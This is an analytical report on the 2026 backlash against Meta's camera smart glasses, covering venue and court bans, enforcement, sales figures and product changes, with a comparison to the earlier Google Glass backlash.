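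Venues have a better reason to restrict the glasses than to restrict guide dogs, however, because the glasses can record other customers. The law requires what is reasonable, which depends on the place and on what else the venue can offer. If a waiter will read out the menu, the pub has a stronger case for keeping its ban. A cinema would find it harder to justify taking the glasses from a deaf customer who needs them for subtitles, unless it could provide subtitles another way. In a changing room, other people's privacy should usually prevail. Hughes accepts restrictions there and in courtrooms and medical settings.

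A venue can also restrict only the camera. Hughes objects that bans on the whole device take away calls, messages and audio, which don't involve recording anyone. But staff can't easily tell whether someone is using the camera, so a rule against filming relies on trusting the wearer. The venue could let a blind customer who needs the camera use it to read at her table, but not to record. It would have to tell the staff at the door, or they might turn her away before she could explain.

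## What the backlash changed in venues, sales and the product

By December 2026, criticism of the glasses had clearly changed the rules at some British venues, but its effect on sales and on the product is much harder to establish. A venue usually explains a new rule, so its statement, the date and any older rule on the same subject are good evidence of why it acted. People who decide against buying a pair leave no such record, so researchers would have to compare places or periods with more and less criticism to find out how many did so. For design changes, a company's own explanation is better evidence than a reporter's guess, and a feature that engineers were already working on in February can't be a response to a name that spread in March.

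### Bans that followed complaints about filming

Monopoly Events, which runs comic conventions in Edinburgh, Manchester and other British cities, banned all wearable recording devices in July. Its statement, quoted in STV News' *Smart glasses banned from upcoming Scottish Comic Con to stop 'secret filming'*, says most of the "talent and agents" it consulted considered the devices a violation of their privacy. They felt the glasses were spoiling conversations with fans at signing tables, and several said they might stop coming. Many ordinary visitors were uncomfortable too.

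This is very clear evidence that the cause was secret filming rather than the insult. Monopoly sells access to celebrities, so when they threatened to stay away, it would probably have acted whatever people on Bluesky called the glasses.

More British venues restricted the glasses in August. PetaPixel's *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (2026) lists the London restaurateur Jeremy King, who said he would allow no invasion of his guests' privacy "other than with the eyes we were born with". ATG Theatres also banned the glasses, and the private members' club Soho House said it would ask people to take them off. By 3 September, Houghton's *More Music Venues Ban Smart Glasses To Protect Fan Privacy* (2026) had reported bans at music venues and festivals.

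The list also included the pub chain Wetherspoon, which would have been by far the largest addition, with more than 800 pubs. But Wetherspoon denied having banned the glasses, according to *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses ‘Ban’ Reports* (Carey, 2026). It already forbade customers to record people covertly, whether with glasses or phones, and its "instinct" was to ask wearers to turn their cameras off. Headlines in August overstated the number of bans. One in The Next Web on 20 August described cinemas as "banning" the glasses, but the article beneath it, *Meta smart glasses* (Constantin, 2026), reports that the UK Cinema Association knew of no outright ban by any of its members.

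On 2 September, Hamburg's state parliament adopted a motion from the Social Democrats and the Greens that calls for banning smart glasses on public transport and in swimming pools and saunas. According to Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun*, the parties argue in the motion that many people have no choice but to take the bus or train every day, and that bathers should be able to count on their privacy. The point about transport is a good one, because a commuter can't switch underground lines to avoid the glasses the way a diner can choose one of King's restaurants.

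Hamburg's motion has not yet become a ban, and Potsdam considered one earlier. Die Zeit's *Potsdam soll smarte Brillen mit Kameras in Bädern verbieten* (2026) reported that the city was considering the issue of camera glasses in its pools by early June. That was a month before the backlash peaked.

Norway's plans are the most ambitious. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) reports that the government announced on 5 October that it would propose a temporary ban in selected places, including parks, beaches, schools, museums and health facilities. The government gave no date for the bill. Parks and beaches matter because men film many of the pickup videos in such places, where no owner can turn them away. Australia's government has proposed restrictions in federal workplaces.

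The Dutch regulator prefers to rely on venue owners. Soares reports that the regulator urges them to ban the glasses through house rules, the conditions of entry a business or institution sets for its premises.

### Bans with other causes

Some institutions restricted smart glasses before people were calling them "pervert glasses". The cruise line MSC banned them from its ships in December 2025, according to Sutrich's column *Everyone hates glassholes*. The column is mainly about the US Air Force, which has forbidden its members to wear smart glasses with "photo, video, or artificial intelligence capabilities" while in uniform. This rule probably predates the new name too, since Sutrich discusses it alongside an advert from the February 2026 Super Bowl and uses the old insult for Google Glass wearers. It is a dress rule, set out in the same sentence of the regulations that forbids mirrored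 lenses, and members may still wear the glasses out of uniform.

Philadelphia's courts announced a ban on smart glasses in March to protect witnesses and jurors from intimidation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly courts will ban all smart eyeglasses starting next week* (2026). The term "pervert glasses" caught on that month, but a defendant's friend filming a witness is a different danger from a man collecting chat-up videos. Gizmodo reports another problem in a London court, where a judge noticed frequent pauses from a man who was using smart glasses to receive answers during cross-examination.

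New York's state courts followed with a memorandum on 1 July. The New York State Bar Association's *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings* traces the concern to earlier in the year, when members of Mark Zuckerberg's security team wore smart glasses to court.

Taking pictures in court without permission was already illegal in England and Wales, and people can be prosecuted for contempt. Since August, security staff have also taken the glasses away at the entrance. Local Government Lawyer's *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals* points out that visitors may still bring in smartphones, which can record just as well. The existing ban on pictures doesn't explain why the glasses are treated differently. The courts are concerned that people can film with them without drawing attention, which is also the public's main complaint about the glasses.

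The British cinemas' association cited both film piracy and customers' privacy when it announced in August that many operators were restricting the glasses. Its 2014 guidance on Google Glass, which Constantin found still on its website, advises cinemas to ask customers not to bring wearable cameras into auditoriums, whether or not a film is playing. San Diego Comic-Con had a similar rule in 2014 to protect the footage it screens, Digital Trends reported at the time.

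Cinemas would have had a rule against wearable cameras even without the backlash, because the guidance had been on the website for twelve years. But the association announced the new policies in the same month that the restaurants and theatres announced theirs. It seems likely that the backlash led cinemas to apply the old rule, and that piracy gave them a second reason. The Air Force's rule, by contrast, can be explained without the backlash.

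### How a venue enforces a ban

A ban on wearing the glasses is easier to enforce than a ban on covert filming, though it looks harsher. Staff only have to recognise the frames, not work out whether the camera is on. Carey notes that they may also be unable to tell whether the wearer is streaming live or saving the video. Phil Clapp, who ran the cinema association in 2014 and still does, made this argument about Google Glass. Because it was hard to tell when the device was recording, he said, "our approach is a precautionary one".

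Smart glasses are hard to recognise in a crowd. A trained steward can find the visible camera on Meta's Ray-Bans at arm's length, but has little time to check everyone's glasses as people arrive for a concert. Other brands may have cameras that are harder to spot. Gizmodo reported that when Philadelphia's courts announced their ban, they had no plans to check people's eyewear at the entrance. A bus driver in Hamburg would find a ban harder to enforce than a court would, having no guards or security queue.

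Most venues will depend on signs, ticket conditions and other customers' complaints. A penalty helps because staff may not notice the glasses until someone is well inside. Monopoly warns that wearers might have to leave and forfeit any autographs or photographs they have paid for but not yet received. That should discourage a fan who has spent a lot to meet an actor, but it will do less to deter someone who came to make a prank video and hasn't bought anything.

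Prescription lenses make bans more awkward to enforce. New York's courts tell visitors who need glasses to bring an ordinary pair and hand the smart glasses to an officer. The hacker conference DEF CON also made no exception and told attendees to pack "non-violating eyewear", according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). This works for people who know the rule before they leave home. In England, court staff give a receipt for things they keep, which usually lets the owner collect them on the way out, according to the government's visitor guide, *Going through security at a court or tribunal building*. But a short-sighted witness whose only pair is kept would have to give evidence without being able to see properly.

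A theatre could deal with the same problem by covering the camera with an opaque sticker, as some nightclubs do with phones. The customer could keep the glasses on and see the play, and an usher could check the sticker at the interval. But a sticker wouldn't stop the microphones from recording, and it wouldn't suit a blind customer who needs the camera.

Other organisers regulate behaviour instead of the device. The Burning Man festival updated its privacy guidelines to require explicit consent before anyone records another person, according to OECD's *Burning Man 2026 Enacts Consent Rules Amid AI Glasses Privacy Concerns* (2026). This is fairer to wearers who only listen to music, and it covers phones too. It is presumably also acceptable to EssilorLuxottica, whose spokesperson said that rules should apply consistently across technologies. But organisers can enforce the rule only if someone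 notices the filming, and with these glasses people often don't. No venue seems to have published figures on how many pairs its staff have found, so it isn't known how well either approach works.

### Did people stop buying them?

Sales were growing quickly when the backlash began, and Meta had sold more than seven million pairs the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, companies shipped about 2.25 million pairs of smart glasses without displays, 167% more than a year earlier, and Meta's share was 69.2%, according to Sataua. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, up 127%, including 3.4 million from Meta, or 81.3%.

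Meta's share differs so much between the first-quarter and half-year counts that they probably don't cover the same products. Subtracting the first from the second gives about 1.95 million pairs for the spring, fewer than in the winter, but this isn't reliable evidence of early trouble.

The latest figures suggest that sales growth slowed sharply over the summer. EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue rose 20% at constant exchange rates from July to September, to €486 million from €402 million a year earlier. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story, says that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year. Activists replaced the London adverts and British venues announced their bans in the same quarter.

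Growth would probably have slowed even without a backlash, though the timing fits one. Omdia's 127% growth figure implies that all companies together shipped only about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If Meta sold seven million over the whole year, it must have sold at least five million in the second half. These figures are rough because shipments and sales aren't quite the same thing, but the boom clearly came late in 2025. Growth in the first half of 2026 looks so high because it is measured against the months before the boom, while third-quarter growth is measured against a period when the glasses were already selling well.

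The 20% is also a poor measure of how many people bought camera glasses, because it measures revenue and the range launched in June was cheaper. If the average pair brought in 10% less money than before, the company would have had to sell a third more pairs for revenue to rise 20%. But the wearables category also includes Nuance Audio, EssilorLuxottica's glasses for people with hearing loss. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) mentions that a new version went on sale in mid-September. If Nuance Audio revenue grew faster than 20%, revenue from the AI glasses grew by less than 20%. The company doesn't publish a separate total for the AI glasses.

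Some shoppers may have been waiting for newer glasses. Meta introduced new models on 23 September, a week before the quarter ended, and Google plans to launch its own glasses by the end of the year.

Even so, rising sales don't disprove a backlash, because Meta might have sold more if nobody had objected. If sales would have doubled without the controversy but rose by only 20%, Meta would have lost 40% of its potential sales while still reporting growth. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may be close to zero. New models also attract buyers who would otherwise have gone without, and Meta introduced four in 2025 before adding the cheaper range in June.

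Sales figures also leave out most of the people who are angry. The glasses can sell well to the few million people who want them even if far more people dislike being near them. A sale doesn't show that the owner still wears the glasses, either. Danielle, the travel host who gave hers up, counts the same as someone who wears a pair every day.

A worldwide total could hide a fall in sales in the countries where the backlash was loudest. Dutch buyers have heard their regulator advise against the glasses, and many British buyers have read about the bans, but people elsewhere may never have heard the name "pervert glasses". EssilorLuxottica says every region contributed to its growth, but that growth is for the whole group, which mostly sells ordinary lenses and frames. The companies could check for a local effect with figures they already have. They could compare sales of the same model at the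 same price, before and after July, in a country such as the Netherlands and in one with little critical coverage.

### Investors and shops

Investors worried about the glasses before customers gave any clear sign of rejecting them. By October, EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved from a year earlier, when the company was worth a record €149 billion. Analysts told Reuters that the fall began with concerns about the company's governance and its smart glasses, particularly privacy and sales expectations. The shares rose 14% on 21 October because ordinary eyewear had sold better than expected.

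The fall in the share price isn't a good measure of the backlash. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein described the possibility that smart glasses will disrupt traditional eyewear as a "sword of Damocles" over the company, which makes most of its money from ordinary glasses. They worried that smart glasses, perhaps sold by Google, would succeed and take its customers. An investor could sell the shares for that reason even while expecting the backlash to fade soon.

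Only one retailer has clearly withdrawn the glasses. Soares reports that the Dutch optician chain Hans Anders stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in its shops in the Netherlands and Belgium in October, a month before the Dutch regulator advised people not to buy them.

Shops had already come under pressure. The Stop Smart Glasses campaign began in August with a database of shops selling the glasses in Ireland and Britain, according to The Irish Times (2026). The campaign's targets include opticians. In Germany, HateAid's criminal complaint named four retailers as well as Meta. Opticians have less to lose than Meta by dropping the glasses, since they can sell the same customers other frames. They also may not want to explain the recording light to worried patients.

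If other chains follow Hans Anders, sales could fall without a change in demand, though determined buyers can still order a pair online. Hans Anders is only one chain, and its decision is better evidence that the glasses had become a nuisance for some shops than that Dutch customers no longer wanted them.

### Changes to the glasses

Meta has presented one change to the glasses, the July update to the recording light, as an answer to privacy concerns. Mosseri made his promise about pickup videos in reply to a user's question, but Meta denied that Wired's article had prompted it to remove the facial recognition code.

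The most radical change was removing the camera. In September, Meta introduced camera-free Ray-Bans at S$450 (about US$350), according to The Straits Times. ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica et Meta dégainent de nouveaux modèles de lunettes connectées* (2026) dates the unveiling of the new range to the evening of 23 September.

The model without a camera can't be used to film women secretly, and it takes no pictures that could reach a data annotator. For people like Martino Wong, who mostly uses his glasses for calls, the camera caused all the trouble. Blind people who want help reading a bus number would get little from this model. Someone who wants to make pickup videos will buy one of the models with cameras, which Meta still sells.

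The launch of the camera-free model doesn't by itself show that Meta was retreating in response to the backlash, though the company may have hoped to win over people who feared being called creeps. Companies usually need more than a summer to design and manufacture a new pair of glasses. Leaving out the camera can also save weight, power and money, and Amazon began selling smart glasses without one in 2019, long before this controversy.

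Bystanders may not benefit much unless they can tell the new model from the old ones. A stranger who sees thick black Ray-Bans across a train carriage can't be expected to know which version they are, just as the parent at the play couldn't tell that the correspondent's pair was dead.

Reporters linked the backlash to Meta's patent for a "mute or lock" switch, enforced by the hardware, that can shut down one or more sensors. Tangermann suggested in August that Meta very likely wanted to use the switch to control its worst users, and The Independent called it a "kill switch". Meta didn't respond to Futurism's questions.

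The dates count against this explanation. Meta filed the document on 6 February, three weeks before the Swedish investigation and a month before the posts on Bluesky, and the work may be older still. Tangermann says that the patent office granted the patent in August, but the number in his link has the format used for published applications. The office normally publishes these 18 months after the earliest filing they rely on, which would put that filing in early 2025. Meta may well have had privacy in mind, though not this scandal, because people had already been criticising camera glasses for years.

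A lock controlled by the wearer would also do little to stop the worst users, because a man who wants to film women would leave the camera unlocked. It would be more useful to wearers themselves, such as a couple who could lock the camera before taking the glasses into the bedroom so that a misheard "Hey Meta" wouldn't take a picture. If other people could see that the camera was locked, an usher could ask a customer to lock it instead of taking away her prescription glasses. The document mentions augmented reality devices but doesn't commit Meta to any product, and companies patent many things they never sell.

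European regulators have asked for changes that would protect bystanders better. In October the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) encouraged companies to limit continuous recording and livestreaming, blur people in the background and restrict the camera in sensitive places. If the camera were automatically disabled at swimming pools, staff would not have to inspect anyone's glasses, but the device would need to detect its location.

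Apple may try to benefit from Meta's poor reputation. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, whose report Sataua cites, says Apple plans to unveil its first smart glasses in June 2027 and make privacy central to them. The glasses would process AI requests on the device and avoid facial recognition and constant recording. Apple hasn't confirmed these plans, and Gurman's report doesn't establish whether Apple chose these features because of the backlash.

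Processing requests on the device would resolve the complaint that began in Nairobi, provided Apple didn't also collect the pictures for review. Leaving out facial recognition would make it harder for a wearer to learn a stranger's name. But Apple's glasses are expected to have cameras too, and a wearer can make a pickup video with only a minute or two of ordinary recording. A woman on a beach would be better off only if she could see that the camera was on.

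## How it compares with the backlash against Google Glass

People who expect Meta's glasses to fail often point to Google Glass, a camera headset that Google sold to consumers for less than two years. Il Foglio's *Are ‘glassholes’ making a comeback?* (July 2026) suggested that the pattern was about to repeat, and that the insult "glasshole" had marked the start of Glass's decline. That prediction relies on an accurate account of why Glass failed, and Glass had many problems besides its nickname.

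### From the launch to the end of sales

Google announced Glass on 4 April 2012. At its developer conference that year, skydivers wearing the device jumped from a plane over San Francisco, landed on the roof of the hall and rode bikes onto the stage, filming as they went. Glass had a camera, a processor and a screen the size of a stamp, mounted on the edge of a glasses frame. Wearers could use voice commands to search the web, get directions or record video.

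Google at first restricted who could buy Glass. Early in 2013 it invited people to say on social media what they would do with the device, and the winners could buy it for $1,500. Techcitement quotes the entry of software developer Andre Torrez, who offered to record people's faces and locations and "give it to a massive advertising company". The first units shipped in April 2013 to developers who had signed up at the conference, according to eWeek's *Google Offers Glass Etiquette Lessons for Users*. Google called its early users Explorers.

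A Seattle bar, the 5 Point Cafe, had banned Glass a month earlier. It announced on Facebook that "ass kickings will be encouraged for violators", according to The Register's *Seattle drinking den bans Google Glass geeks* (2013). The owner, Dave Meinert, admitted that this was partly a joke. But he told a radio station, in remarks carried by The Washington Times (2013), that people went to his "sometimes seedy" bar to be anonymous and didn't want to be secretly filmed. Lost Lake, another Seattle venue, banned Glass that November after a customer refused to stop using it. Meinert owned Lost Lake too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clash over Google Glass shows hurdles facing wearable tech* (2014), so the two bans reflect one man's opinion.

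Cinemas and casinos worried that Glass would hurt their business. The Motion Picture Association of America warned cinemas that people could record films with Glass, and some cinemas threw wearers out. Las Vegas casinos banned wearers because they might use the device to cheat, according to Noble and Roberts's academic critique of the product, *Through Google-Colored Glass(es)*.

In May 2013 members of Congress wrote to Google with questions about privacy, including about facial recognition. By early June Google had said it would not allow facial recognition apps on Glass. Noble and Roberts think this made little difference, because other developers' software could still add the feature. Still, Google made a public promise, and Meta has made none about its own plans for facial recognition.

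In advice published in February 2014, Google told Glass wearers to ask permission before filming and not to stand alone in a corner staring at people while recording them. It also told them not to be "creepy or rude (aka, a 'Glasshole')". Time (2014) thought this was Google's first public use of the word "Glasshole".

After a one-day public sale in April 2014, Google opened sales to everyone in May, still at $1,500. According to Newcomb (2015) in *From 'Glassholes' to Privacy Issues*, Google announced on 15 January 2015 that it would stop selling the first edition to individuals after 19 January. Google described this as a graduation, moved the team out of its research lab and promised new versions. It was expected to keep selling Glass to businesses.

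### Sarah Slocum and Kyle Russell

This year, Gizmodo could not document any case of a Glass wearer being punched in the face, but it found two incidents in which someone took Glass off a wearer by force, both in San Francisco in early 2014.

Sarah Slocum, a technology writer, had owned Glass for about a month when she wore it to Molotov's, a punk bar, in the early hours of 22 February. Witnesses told a local television station that people were excited to see how it worked, but that some became upset that she might record them and asked her to take it off. A woman told her, "You're killing the city." Slocum said she wanted to get "this white trash on tape", and a man pulled the device off her face and ran out. According to police in ABC News' *Google Glass Snatched Right Off a User's Face* (2014), she chased him and got it back, but someone had stolen her purse by the time she returned. By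 one account, the only person who threw a punch was a friend of Slocum's responding to a heckler.

Slocum said that she started filming only after people had insulted her. But in her video she mocks women for shielding themselves "like I'm recording them" when, as The Stranger (2014) pointed out, she was. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had tested Glass, saw "a large measure of irrationality" in such reactions, and said the device couldn't invade anyone's privacy badly enough to justify beating someone up. He was right about the violence, but people who couldn't tell what the device was doing had good reason to ask her to take it off.

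Seven weeks later Kyle Russell, a reporter for Business Insider, covered a march against evictions that centred on a Google lawyer. In a column quoted in CBS News' *Reporter Gets Google Glass Snatched From His Face*, he wrote that afterwards he "mindlessly" put on Glass instead of squeezing it into his bag. As he walked to the station, a woman put her hand on his face, yelled "Glass!", took the device and smashed it on the ground. Nothing in his account suggests that she thought he was filming her. According to Mission Local, his anger gave way to understanding, and he imagined that his shock was slight compared with what displaced residents felt every day.

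Noble and Roberts write of "physical beatings" in Seattle, San Francisco and Paris, which conflicts with Gizmodo's finding. Their example from Paris is a case of hostility to wearable cameras, but not to Glass. Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer, said staff at a McDonald's there had manhandled him and thrown him out in 2012, before Google had shipped Glass to anyone outside the company. He was wearing a device he had designed himself.

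Many wearers told the Los Angeles Times that they had met little or no hostility. Confrontations over Meta's glasses also seem to end without punches. Gizmodo describes a video from Pacific Beach in San Diego in which a man grabs for an influencer's glasses, but gets the influencer to leave mostly by talking and being physically intimidating.

### Anger at technology workers in San Francisco

The woman who told Slocum she was killing the city was complaining about the technology industry's effect on it, as well as about the camera. Noble and Roberts explain that California's Ellis Act let landlords evict every tenant in a building by declaring that they were leaving the rental business. Many then turned the flats into expensive condominiums. Noble and Roberts cite a Newsweek report that these evictions rose 175% in 2013. Residents blamed well-paid technology workers for driving up rents.

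Protesters blocked Google's private buses and smashed windows. The buses became a target because they were easy to see. They carried employees from San Francisco to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, and at first used public bus stops without paying the city. A master's thesis cited by Noble and Roberts found that rents near the stops rose 20%, compared with an average of 5%. This doesn't prove that the buses raised rents, since Google presumably put its stops where its employees already wanted to live. But landlords advertised the stops as a perk, so local people had some reason to connect the buses with rising rents.

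Google Glass cost $1,500, and for its first year Google largely decided who could buy it. Noble and Roberts conclude that San Franciscans saw wearers as "Classholes" as well as glassholes. Journalists were already connecting Glass with class resentment in 2014, when Salon's *The Google Glass Day of Judgment* described wearing it in that climate as "equivalent to choosing sides".

Some enthusiasts made the backlash worse. In early 2013 Tom Madonna, who co-owned a San Francisco bar, mocked newcomers who liked to show off that they worked in technology. Robert Scoble, a technology writer who was eager to get Glass, warned bartenders that its wearers would often be "influencers, rich", and added that he tipped well and drank a lot of expensive Scotch.

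Noble and Roberts built their argument from press reports and earlier scholarship, not from interviews with people who objected to Glass. Their argument fits Russell's case very well and helps explain Slocum's. It is less useful for the 5 Point, whose owner talked about secret filming. It also doesn't transfer easily to Meta's glasses, which are far cheaper and available to anyone from an optician. Critics of Meta's glasses talk about harassment and rarely mention rent.

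### What the two insults accuse people of

The first people to use "glasshole" were complaining about annoying behaviour, not the camera. The earliest example in Word Spy's online dictionary entry, *glasshole*, dates from 7 April 2012, three days after Google announced Glass. In it, the blogger Dan Wearsch wondered whether he should ignore his family to answer a friend request, and proposed the word for people who neglect the physical world in favour of a digital display. Time credited the word to a Twitter account called Startup L. Jackson, but that account's post came six months later and described a "know-it-all guy you've always hated" who now had the internet attached to his face. An early Urban Dictionary definition, quoted in Ragan's *Google to Glass users*, described someone who keeps talking to the device and ignores everyone else.

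The word "glasshole" came to refer to filming as well once people began to meet wearers. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2013, people called wearers glassholes both for looking pretentious and for pointing cameras at others, according to a USA Today article that Word Spy quotes. That April, Greenfield (2013) wrote in *The Rise of the Term ‘Glasshole,’ Explained by Linguists* that the word is a satisfying blend because its two halves overlap in sound. The linguist Ben Zimmer told her that it was also the obvious choice because people already knew similar words such as "Masshole", an insult for an inconsiderate driver from Massachusetts.

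Zimmer's comparison helps explain how the insult works. "Masshole" describes a person, and someone from Massachusetts can avoid the name by driving considerately. A Glass wearer could likewise avoid being a glasshole by taking the device off at dinner and asking before filming. Google could therefore use the word in its own advice to customers about how not to earn it. Meta can't do that with "pervert glasses", because the name describes the product and applies however courteously the wearer behaves.

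People also used "glasshole" loosely. Time observed that someone who disliked the idea of Google Glass might use it for anyone who had spent $1,500 on an unfinished product. UploadVR's *Do Meta Glasses Make You A "Glasshole"?* argues that the old word, which some people now use for Meta's customers, unfairly defines everyone who wears such a device. But the newer name is harder on innocent wearers, because being suspected of a sexual motive is much more serious than being called rude.

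People also worried about sexual misuse of Google Glass. Scientific American's *How Not to Be Crass Wearing Google's Glass* advised wearers to put the device away in locker rooms and other places where people might suspect them of ogling. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog called Glass "a perfect stalker's tool". These were mostly predictions, though, while the popular insult "glasshole" described something people had already seen, wearers who offended others by paying them too little attention. In pickup videos filmed with Meta's glasses, the offence is that a man gives a woman unwanted attention and then shows her to his followers.

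### The two products side by side

The table compares Glass, as consumers could buy it between 2013 and 2015, with Meta's glasses in 2026.

| | Google Glass | Meta's glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Obvious headset with a small screen over one eye | Ordinary-looking spectacles or sunglasses |
| Price | $1,500 | From $299 |
| Numbers in use | Tens of thousands of people in the consumer programme in late 2014 | More than seven million pairs sold in 2025; number in regular use unknown |
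| Recording signal | A lit screen that others could see, but which was also on at other times | A small LED that is very hard to see outdoors |
| AI functions | Voice commands and web search; Google barred facial recognition apps | An assistant that answers questions about what the camera sees; facial recognition considered but not released |
| Audience for clips | YouTube and social networks, before TikTok and Instagram Reels existed | Short-video feeds that can show a stranger's clip to millions |
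| Documented misuse | A few disputes over filming, including Slocum's | Hundreds of pickup and prank videos, some of them staged |
| Whom the insult names | The wearer | The object, and by implication anyone wearing it |

People near a Glass wearer had too many false alarms about being recorded, while people near someone in Ray-Bans are more likely to get no warning at all. The screen on the later version of Glass was bright enough for other people to notice, but Weblog the World complained that it was clearly on even when the camera might not be recording.

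Technology for detecting Glass was already available in 2014. Noble and Roberts describe "Glasshole Free", free software by the artist Julian Oliver that could run on a tiny computer in a café and sound an alarm when Glass was nearby. Another program could disconnect wearers from the café's Wi-Fi. The phone apps that detect Meta's glasses are more useful, because Glass was easy to spot by eye and Meta's glasses often aren't.

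Little misuse of Glass was documented, partly because it had few users. If one wearer in a thousand had wanted to film women secretly, a user base of 50,000 would have included only 50 such people, and others would have noticed their headsets. They would also have found it much harder to reach an audience. So the scarcity of such videos in 2014 doesn't show that Glass wearers were less inclined to do this than Meta's customers are.

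### Whether social rejection killed Glass

Some owners stopped wearing Glass because of how others reacted, but people disliked it for different reasons. Shevetank Shah, a consultant in Washington, told Reuters he left his in a drawer because "it looks super nerdy". Strangers got angry at Mat Honan of Wired for wearing Glass. His wife wanted him to film their child's birth, but not with Glass, because she thought something so weird-looking would distract her, according to Slashdot's *A Year With Google Glass*. Neither Shah nor Honan's wife objected to the camera. "Social rejection" therefore covers both embarrassment about a silly-looking gadget and anger about being filmed, and only the anger has much in common with the complaint about Ray-Bans.

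Glass also had serious faults as a product. Gizmodo mentions eye strain and an extremely short battery life. According to a New York Times account quoted by Gruber (2015), Google's engineers disagreed about whether people should wear it all day as a fashionable accessory or only for particular tasks. Nearly all of them regarded it as a prototype. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, knew this too, but wanted to release Glass and improve it with the public's feedback.

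A former employee told the same newspaper that the team knew Glass "wasn't even close to ready for prime time", a remark Colt repeats in *Google knew Glass 'wasn't even close to ready'*. Insiders who talk after a failure may exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming. But Astro Teller, who ran the lab, later admitted publicly that Google had signalled that Glass was a finished product, for instance by putting it on a fashion runway.

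Glass's lack of uses is easier to document. Fortune's *Google Glass future clouded as some early believers lose faith* (2014) reports that Reuters contacted 16 companies that made apps for Glass in November 2014. Nine had stopped or abandoned their projects, mostly because of a lack of customers or the device's limitations, and three more had switched to business customers. Twitter had also withdrawn. "There's no market at this point," said Tom Frencel, whose company had put a Glass game on hold.

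The developers' answers don't rule out hostility, which might have caused some of that shortage of customers. But Google restricted who could buy Glass until the spring of 2014 and charged $1,500 throughout. Few developers could have made a living from so small a group, even without any hostility toward the wearers. Price wasn't the whole problem either, since by November people were selling their headsets on eBay for as little as half the list price, and nobody reported a rush of buyers.

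Glass did better in workplaces. One company's system for surgeons and others was in use at 19 American hospitals, and Boeing was among the firms testing or using Glass apps. A hospital pays for the equipment and has a definite job for it, and the people nearby know why a surgeon is wearing it. With so many differences, we can't conclude from Glass's survival at work that public hostility was the main reason it failed elsewhere, even though the camera was the same.

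Polling is also inconclusive. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) reports that 53% of Americans thought life would change for the worse if most people wore "implants or other devices that constantly show them information" about their surroundings, while 37% expected an improvement. Men were almost evenly divided, but women expected a change for the worse by 59% to 29%. Interviewers telephoned 1,001 adults between 13 and 18 February 2014, just before Slocum's night at Molotov's.

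Pew's question asked about a future in which most people had such devices, and it included implants, which some respondents may have disliked much more than a headset. It didn't mention Glass, cameras or being filmed. Pew's report gave Glass as an example, and PBS told its readers to "think: Google Glass", but respondents may have been thinking of something else. Women may have answered differently from men because they feared secret filming, but they could equally have disliked the idea of constant information. Comparing Pew's 53% with the 67% in France who called smart glasses a privacy risk in January 2026 doesn't show that hostility has grown.

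Noble and Roberts cite another poll, by the research firm Toluna, and write that 72% of the public hated Glass because of privacy concerns. If the poll took place as described, Gizmodo is wrong to say there was no polling specifically about Glass in 2014. But Noble and Roberts took the figure from another writer and don't give the poll's question, so it's unclear whether the 72% hated Glass or only had a privacy concern about it.

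The success of Meta's glasses is more informative than any of these polls. They have a camera, a rude nickname and a long list of bans, yet their sales were still growing in the summer of 2026. Public hostility alone is evidently not enough to stop people buying camera glasses that are cheap and useful. The comparison isn't perfect, because Ray-Bans are harder to spot and their wearers avoid much of the hostility that Explorers met. Still, Glass would probably have failed as a consumer product even if nobody had thought of the word "glasshole", though the insult gave owners another reason to stop wearing it.

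### Whether Meta's glasses will go the same way

Critics have a stronger case against Meta's glasses than they had against Google Glass. Glass Explorers mostly annoyed people, while some of Meta's customers have harassed women and published the evidence themselves. Celebrities, whom Meta needs for its marketing, have also joined the backlash. Il Foglio reports that the influencer Livvy Dunne asked followers to stop filming her at airports, where several had worn Meta's glasses, and that the singer Lorde swore about the glasses on stage at a festival sponsored by Meta.

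Google also tried, without success, to make its device fashionable. Glass appeared in a 12-page Vogue story and on models at New York Fashion Week, but Bentley University argues that the publicity backfired once users discovered how clunky and buggy the product was. Meta is unlikely to have the same problem, because its glasses play music and take calls reliably. The glasses Kylie Jenner promotes for Meta also don't put a screen over one eye, as Glass did.

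Meta's glasses have also already outlasted Google Glass, which complicates the prediction. Google ended consumer sales 21 months after the first units shipped, while the Ray-Ban Meta glasses went on sale in 2023 and were still selling well three years later. People who stop using the camera out of embarrassment can still wear them as sunglasses with speakers. Glass was expensive and had no similar fallback use.

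Google had few competitors, so when it withdrew, consumers had little left to buy. Snap has now unveiled its own glasses, and Apple, Samsung and Google are preparing theirs. If the nickname ruined Meta's brand, some of its customers would probably switch to another company's camera glasses. Bystanders would be better off if those customers chose Halliday, which Il Foglio also mentions, because its glasses have microphones but no camera.

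Some people expected the public to get used to Glass. *Putting Google Glass on Ann Landers* (Bracy, 2014) cites the researcher Adam Thierer, who pointed out that the camera had prompted Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to write their 1890 article on the right to privacy. People later adjusted, partly by buying cameras of their own. The paper also quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who thought that bars might try to ban Glass but would lose in the long run, as they had with mobile phones. UploadVR now makes much the same argument about Meta's glasses, since people already tolerate phones with cameras and microphones.

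This history is selective. Cameras and phones come to mind because people adopted them, but they didn't adopt Glass. Zittrain expected the bans to fail especially once everyone had a streaming device, but most people still don't own smart glasses. He didn't welcome that future, and proposed letting a group, such as a class of students, vote against recording and have nearby devices display a warning. People could also usually see the cameras they adapted to, and it is harder to develop manners around a device when nobody knows who is using it.

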